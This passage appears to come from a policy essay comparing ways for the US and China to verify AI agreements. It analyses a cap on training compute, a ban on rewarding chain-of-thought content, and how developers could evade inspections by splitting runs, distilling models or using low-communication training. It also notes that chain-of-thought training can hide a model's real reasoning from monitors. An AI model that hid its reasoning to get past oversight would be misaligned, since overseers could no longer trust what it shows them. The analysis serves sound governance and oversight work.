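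| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Whom outsiders must trust | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered transparency | Researchers, and auditors from both governments | Weights, approved reports, and people | The auditors, and both governments to approve honest reports | Whatever people remember |
| Strict algorithmic security | The same people, who stay | Weights and a verdict | The auditors, with no way to question them | Little, if the confinement holds |
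| Delayed publication | Complete daily records, with public fingerprints | Everything except weights and some data, months later | The developer, not to omit records | Nearly everything, late |
| Publishing evidence about risk | Investigators with broad access | Findings and as much evidence as the company allows | The investigators' honesty, and the company's redactions | Safety methods, and hints about training |
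| Sealed checks | Saved models, code and data | "Match" or "no match" | The equipment | Job sizes and timing |

### A cap on training runs

Suppose the two governments ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a campus with a million of them needs at least

10²⁷ / (10⁶ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days, to break the cap. Real training runs might use 40% of the chips' capacity, which would stretch this to 29 days. Inspectors who assume perfect efficiency don't have to ask how efficient the developer is, a number it would rather keep to itself. They can ignore any job on the campus that lasts less than 12 days and look more closely at the others.

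A developer could get around this by stopping after ten days, saving the model and resuming under another name. Inspectors would have to add up the computing used in the whole chain of jobs behind each model. A sealed check can do that if the developer declares each job's starting point, which must be either a fresh set of random numbers or the fingerprint of a model that an earlier job produced. The governments would also need a rule for training on another model's outputs. Without one, a developer could use most of its computing to train one model, train a second on the first one's outputs, and count only the computing used for the second.

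Sealed checks therefore suit a cap well. Resident auditors could also verify it by comparing the job records with readings from the devices beside the chips, with little need to read the research. Strict security would give the same answer as a bare verdict. Delayed publication would reveal a breach only months after the developer had started using the oversized model. Evidence about risk would hardly help, because an unusually capable model could come from better methods as easily as from more chips.

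Inspectors might also monitor the cables between chips. Chips training one model have to exchange updates constantly. If the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is two terabytes, which would take 33 minutes over a link limited to one gigabyte a second. Two groups of chips joined by that link would need more than six years to make 100,000 exchanges. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method, DiLoCo, that lets groups of chips exchange updates about 500 times less often. If it worked at this scale, the exchanges for the same training run would take under five days. New algorithms can defeat a physical check in this way, and inspectors who couldn't read the research might not find out in time. This is a good reason to give them some access to it, even if the rule they enforce covers only computing.

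### A ban on a training method

If the governments ban developers from rewarding a model for the content of its chain of thought, job sizes and timing won't help them detect violations, because a forbidden run can use the same chips for the same time as a permitted one.

Resident auditors are probably the best alternative here. They can read the scoring code, look at examples and ask the engineer who wrote it what a strange line is for. They might still disagree about borderline cases, and the public couldn't judge who was right. Under strict security, even the two governments couldn't, because each auditor could report only "yes" or "no", without evidence. Delayed publication would give outsiders the code, but only after the developer had trained the model and perhaps released it. A regulator could still order the developer to withdraw the model.

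Tests of the finished model are weaker evidence. An evaluator might find that the model's written reasoning often omits what the model is really doing, but this can happen without the forbidden training. A clean result is also ambiguous, because the forbidden training can make reasoning look acceptable, which is why it is banned.

A sealed computer can confirm that a run used a particular piece of code, but someone must first read the code to know that it is allowed. Auditors could approve it once and let the machine check that nothing changed. That would suit a long final training run but would be a nuisance in research, where engineers may change code many times a day. The code may also use another AI model for scoring, and the forbidden preference could then be in that model's weights, where no auditor can read it.

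Governments could instead rewrite the ban so that a machine can check it, by requiring developers to strip out the chain of thought before anything reaches the scoring program. A small, published filter between the model and the scorer could do this, and inspectors would have to confirm only that everything passed through it. The filter would also stop the accidents that several companies have reported. However, rewarding the final answer can still shape the reasoning that leads to it, and this approach would help only with methods that governments already know they want to ban.

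| Design | Cap of 10²⁷ operations | Ban on rewarding the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Mostly, with disputes over borderline cases |
| Strict algorithmic security | Yes, if governments believe the verdict | Only on the auditors' word |
| Delayed publication | Yes, but months late | Mostly, but months late |
| Publishing evidence about risk | No | Hints only |
| Sealed checks | Yes, if both sides trust the equipment | Only if the rule is about where data goes |

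These answers apply only to declared chips.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to concede

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 don't commit either of them to share AI research or admit inspectors. Each side chooses what to report through the incident channel, so it is closer to the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention than to verification.

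To verify a cap with sealed checks, the United States would have to disclose where its largest data centres are, how many chips they hold and when big training runs happen. It would also have to let Chinese specialists examine equipment installed beside its most valuable chips. China would have to do the same. An honest chip count might hurt China more, because it would show how many chips the country makes itself and how many it obtained despite American export controls. American officials could use that information to tighten the controls, so Beijing would probably ask for some relief from them first.

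Resident auditors would learn more in the United States than in China, because American companies keep their methods secret while DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of theirs. China would have to let foreigners read code in companies that may also work for its military. Both governments would have to overrule companies that are already wary of much friendlier inspectors. Semafor reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, and Anthropic has refused to show an unredacted study to a committee of an allied parliament.

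A cap on training runs therefore seems the more realistic place to start, because the two governments could check it while revealing the least. They could exchange chip-hour totals for a few declared sites and let each other's inspectors compare those totals with the power supply. The cap wouldn't stop a developer from making its models more dangerous through better methods, and as methods improve, a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. The governments would then have to lower the cap or let auditors see some of the research.
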